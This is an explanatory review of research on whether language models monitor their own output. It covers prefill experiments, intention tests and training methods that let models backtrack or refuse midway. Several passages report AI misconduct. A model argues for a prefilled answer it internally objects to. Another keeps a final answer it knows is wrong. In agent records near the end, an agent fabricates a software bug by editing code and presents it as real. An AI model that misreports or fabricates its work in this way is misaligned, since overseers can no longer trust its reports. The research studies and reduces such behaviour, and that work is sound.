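In another experiment in the J-lens study, the model's output did contain text it would not normally have written. The researchers first asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs. When it had a clear preference, they prefilled its answer with the other option. They also prefilled answers that were wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's preferences. Some described another person making an implausible choice, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing to raise food prices. Others contained a factual error, such as the wrong capital city.

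| Prefilled answer | "BUT" in the J-lens just afterwards | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| Against the model's own preference | Strong | Argued for the prefilled option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11% |
| Wrong about another person's preference, or factually wrong | Much weaker | Corrected itself or ended its turn in nearly every case; argued for the prefilled answer in 3% |

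In the one remaining case of the first kind, the model backtracked only to say it had no preferences. "BUT" was also much weaker both in the base model and when the researchers prefilled the option the model preferred.

The researchers describe "BUT" as an internal objection that the model does not voice. If so, the model can detect an error without correcting it, and can correct one when this sign of detection is weak. "BUT" is strongest when the model doesn't correct itself and much weaker when it does, so it can't be the main signal that triggers corrections. Other words that suggest conflict, such as "false", "despite" and "although", also appear after factual errors in both the base and the post-trained model. They are better candidates for that signal, and removing their vectors would show whether the corrections depend on them.

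Training may explain why the model corrects a wrong capital city but not a choice between animal welfare and food prices. Developers reward factual accuracy, and a wrong capital has an obvious replacement. The choice has no correct answer, and an assistant that often says it has no preferences has had little training in defending them. Once the text contains a choice, arguing for it is also the most natural continuation.

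"BUT" may signal a concession rather than an objection. A model that has to defend its less favoured option is likely to make concessions, and the J-lens could be picking up a "but" from later in the argument. The comparison with preferred options doesn't rule this out, because a stronger case needs fewer concessions. Counting how often the written arguments contain "but" would help test this, though it wouldn't explain the capital letters.

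The result doesn't fit conflict monitoring well, because the prefill has already settled the choice between the candidates and the signal depends on whose preference the prefill violates. The signal looks more like a comparison between the prefilled answer and the one the model would have given.

Dehaene and Naccache mention choice blindness, a human phenomenon that somewhat resembles this. In the best-known version, people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other one. Many then explain why they chose the face they were handed. The usual interpretation is that they never noticed the swap. The model gives the same kind of explanation, but its activations distinguish the swapped choice from its own.

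The study found a milder signal of this kind when Claude played other characters. At the token that marks the start of its turn, the lens often showed "disclaimer" or "fictional", but not when the model answered as Claude. Neither word ranked highly in the base model, and "disclaimer" did not occur in any of the conversations. The signal comes before the reply, as it would have to if the model used it to edit its output. But the user asked for the role, so the reply isn't unwanted, and "disclaimer" might well appear because an assistant playing a villain is about to add one.

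All these readings come from Anthropic's own models. The tests that Nanda's team repeated on Qwen did not include any of the self-monitoring experiments.

### Disowning a word

Lindsey had a model read a sentence and give the word that came to mind, but prefilled its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The model typically apologised and called it an accident. The "BUT" experiment didn't ask the model whether it had meant to choose the option it gave.

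Opus 4.1 could have reached this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response, as any outsider could. Or it could have compared "bread" with what it had been about to say, since later positions can still read the streams at the sentence's tokens. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and added the vector for the prefilled word to the stream while the model read the sentence. Opus 4.1 then apologised less often, and sometimes accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why the sentence had brought it to mind.

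When Lindsey instead added the vector after the prefilled word, while the model read the question about it, apologies did not become rarer. To make the model accept the word, the concept of bread therefore had to be active before the word appeared. Adding the vector for an unrelated word also did not account for the effect.

The intervention worked best slightly more than halfway through the network. It had no such effect about two-thirds of the way through, at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, though many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

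This resembles a speaker comparing what they said with what they meant to say. Both the perceptual loop and the forward models require this comparison, so under either theory, changing the earlier record of the intention should change the model's judgment, and it did. Lindsey suggests, but did not test, that certain attention heads could make the comparison, with the query representing the word in the answer and the key representing the word the model had intended.

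"Intention" may be too strong a word for what Lindsey changed, though. The vector for "bread" could have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a sensible response when the model reread it. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly while the vector was present, so the vector had not overwritten the text, but it may have changed what the model took the sentence to be about.

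*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) produced the opposite mistake without a specially constructed vector. The model answered an open-ended prompt on a topic it chose and correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. The researchers then replaced the information that later tokens read from the user's message with information from a prompt that called for a particular topic, such as haggis. The model now reported a prefill, although it had written every word itself. This is further evidence that the model's verdict depends on comparing the answer with something stored at the user's message. However, an answer about anything else would look out of place after a prompt that pointed to haggis, whoever had written it.

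The study also found that the model makes this comparison immediately before it gives its verdict. That is a check made on request, like answering the question "Did you mean to say that?" Speakers don't need anyone to ask. A second finding comes closer to spontaneous monitoring, since departing from the planned topic raised the entropy of the model's output. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens:

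entropy = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

Entropy is about 0.06 when one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, and about 0.69 when both have 0.5. A rise in entropy means that no continuation stands out as much as before, which resembles the signal in the conflict theory. To count as monitoring, the rise would also have to affect later processing, as conflict does in that theory. Otherwise it is only a sign that the model is in an unfamiliar position.

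Lindsey's random words also make detection easy. "Bread" after an unrelated sentence would look strange to anyone, so a model could detect it without any record of its intentions. A better test would use natural-looking text, such as the complete, conversational answers in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which were written to argue for an assigned position. A model could reliably identify those answers as not its own only if it had some access to what it would have said.

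### Breaking off at a full stop

Models sometimes stop partway through an answer without the user prompting them to. A study that traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku also examined a request that the model did not at first recognise as harmful. The model wrote a sentence of dangerous information, then started the next sentence with "However" and refused to continue.

An inner monitor could not have caught this answer at the start, because no part of the network seems to have represented the dangerous object as a whole before the model wrote its name. Several separate operations had each made part of the word more likely. After the word appeared in the text, the model still did not connect it with the request for instructions, and features linked to harmful requests or refusals were only weakly active. The model made the connection after it restated the request in its own words. When the researchers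 artificially activated a feature for that connection at the earlier token, the model could refuse immediately.

So the model detected the problem by processing what it had already written, but it didn't stop at once. After it restated the request, the probability that it would break off with "I" and refuse was only about 5 per cent. As the sentence went on, grammar and consistency made most other ways of breaking off very unlikely until the next comma or full stop. At the start of the new sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features for sentence beginnings to make "However" more likely.

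The researchers tested the role of the sentence boundary by switching off the features for sentence beginnings. The model kept complying when its attention could change in response, but when they held its attention fixed, it mostly refused anyway, without the word "However". The boundary therefore seems to allow the refusal by changing where the model attends, through a mechanism their method could not trace.

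Human speakers, by contrast, often interrupt themselves within a word. Their delay comes from the time they need to detect the error and stop their muscles. A language model has no such motor delay and runs the whole network again for each token, so in principle it could start a correction at any token. Its delay more likely comes from training on text in which writers rarely abandon a sentence halfway through.

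In theories of speech, the closest match to this case is the outer part of the perceptual loop, in which speakers hear their own words. Some of the same features responded to a harmful request from the user and to the model's own restatement of one. That overlap would be good evidence for a comprehension-based monitor in a person, but it is much weaker evidence in a transformer, because every written token goes through the same layers as the prompt, whoever wrote it. The model may have no mechanism specifically for checking its own output, and may simply refuse once the conversation contains a recognisable request for something dangerous. Moving the restatement into the user's message would help to test this. If the refusal is equally strong there, the model is reacting to harmful text in general.

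A model can also notice an error in its own writing and still fail to correct it. The J-lens study describes a geometry problem where Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the correct answer, 24, in its written reasoning but kept writing 48. At one point it wrote, "The answer will be stated as 48. No! As 24!" Unlike in the "BUT" result, the model voiced its objection, but its final answer was still 48.

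### Teaching a model to go back

Developers can train models to interrupt themselves more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes earlier methods in which the model produces a special reset token and restarts its answer. The training examples contain a harmful passage, the reset token and then a refusal. The loss skips the harmful passage, so the model learns to recover from such text without learning to write it. The paper proposes a more efficient version, in which the model first produces a token that identifies the type of violation, then one that specifies how far to go back.

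Unlike a speaker, who can't take back a word that someone has heard, a model trained this way can retract an error before the user sees it, if the surrounding software withholds the text until it is finished. The model has already written the error and processed it as input, so the repair is overt for the model but covert for the user. This is the nearest thing in language models to a literal perceptual loop, and the token that names the violation records what the model detected. But developers built the loop through training, so it isn't evidence either way about whether a model without that training has anything like it.

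*SafeRI* (2026) works with models that take both images and text, and tries to stop them before they write the first risky token. Each training example is an unsafe answer cut off just before that token, followed by a phrase such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. A separate recogniser reads the model's internal state and switches on a small set of additional weights trained to produce the phrase and the safe continuation.

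By the time the recogniser has produced its score, the model has already calculated the logits for the current token, so the gate can affect only the next run of the network. If the recogniser first reacts when the model is about to output a risky token, the model can still output it. In Hartsuiker and Kolk's model of speech, the inner check is likewise usually too slow to stop a slip before it is spoken. *SafeRI* has the two parts that the editing account needs, a detector and a separate process that changes the output, and researchers can switch them off independently. Nobody has isolated these two parts in a model that didn't have them added.

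Training can also strengthen the link between a model's internal assessment and what it writes. In the J-lens study, researchers took unfinished tasks, in some of which Claude Haiku 4.5 had already done something wrong, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflection. They then tested it without asking for reflection, using 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had edited the code to create one. The model had to continue as that agent and summarise its progress. Training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for explicitly presenting the bug as real.

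After training, the J-lens showed more words such as "honestly" and "truth" as the model finished reading the record. When the researchers removed the vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. Unlike "BUT", these words have a demonstrated effect on whether the model discloses a problem. But the test doesn't show that they detect the fabrication, since they might make the model more candid about whatever it has to report. They were also among the words that increased most in a second test, on role-play with deceptive instructions, which suggests a general shift toward honesty more than a detector for one kind of error.

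Training a model to recover from a mistake may also make it less likely to begin one. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models to recover when their written reasoning turns unsafe. In one example, the original model responds to a harmful request by planning and writing a fabricated news article with invented quotations. The trained model considers the same request but refuses without starting to plan the article. One pair of answers can't show how often this happens. But because it can happen, a fall in harmful answers after such training could mean that the model is catching more errors or that it is making fewer. The rarity of slips in human speech is ambiguous in the same way.
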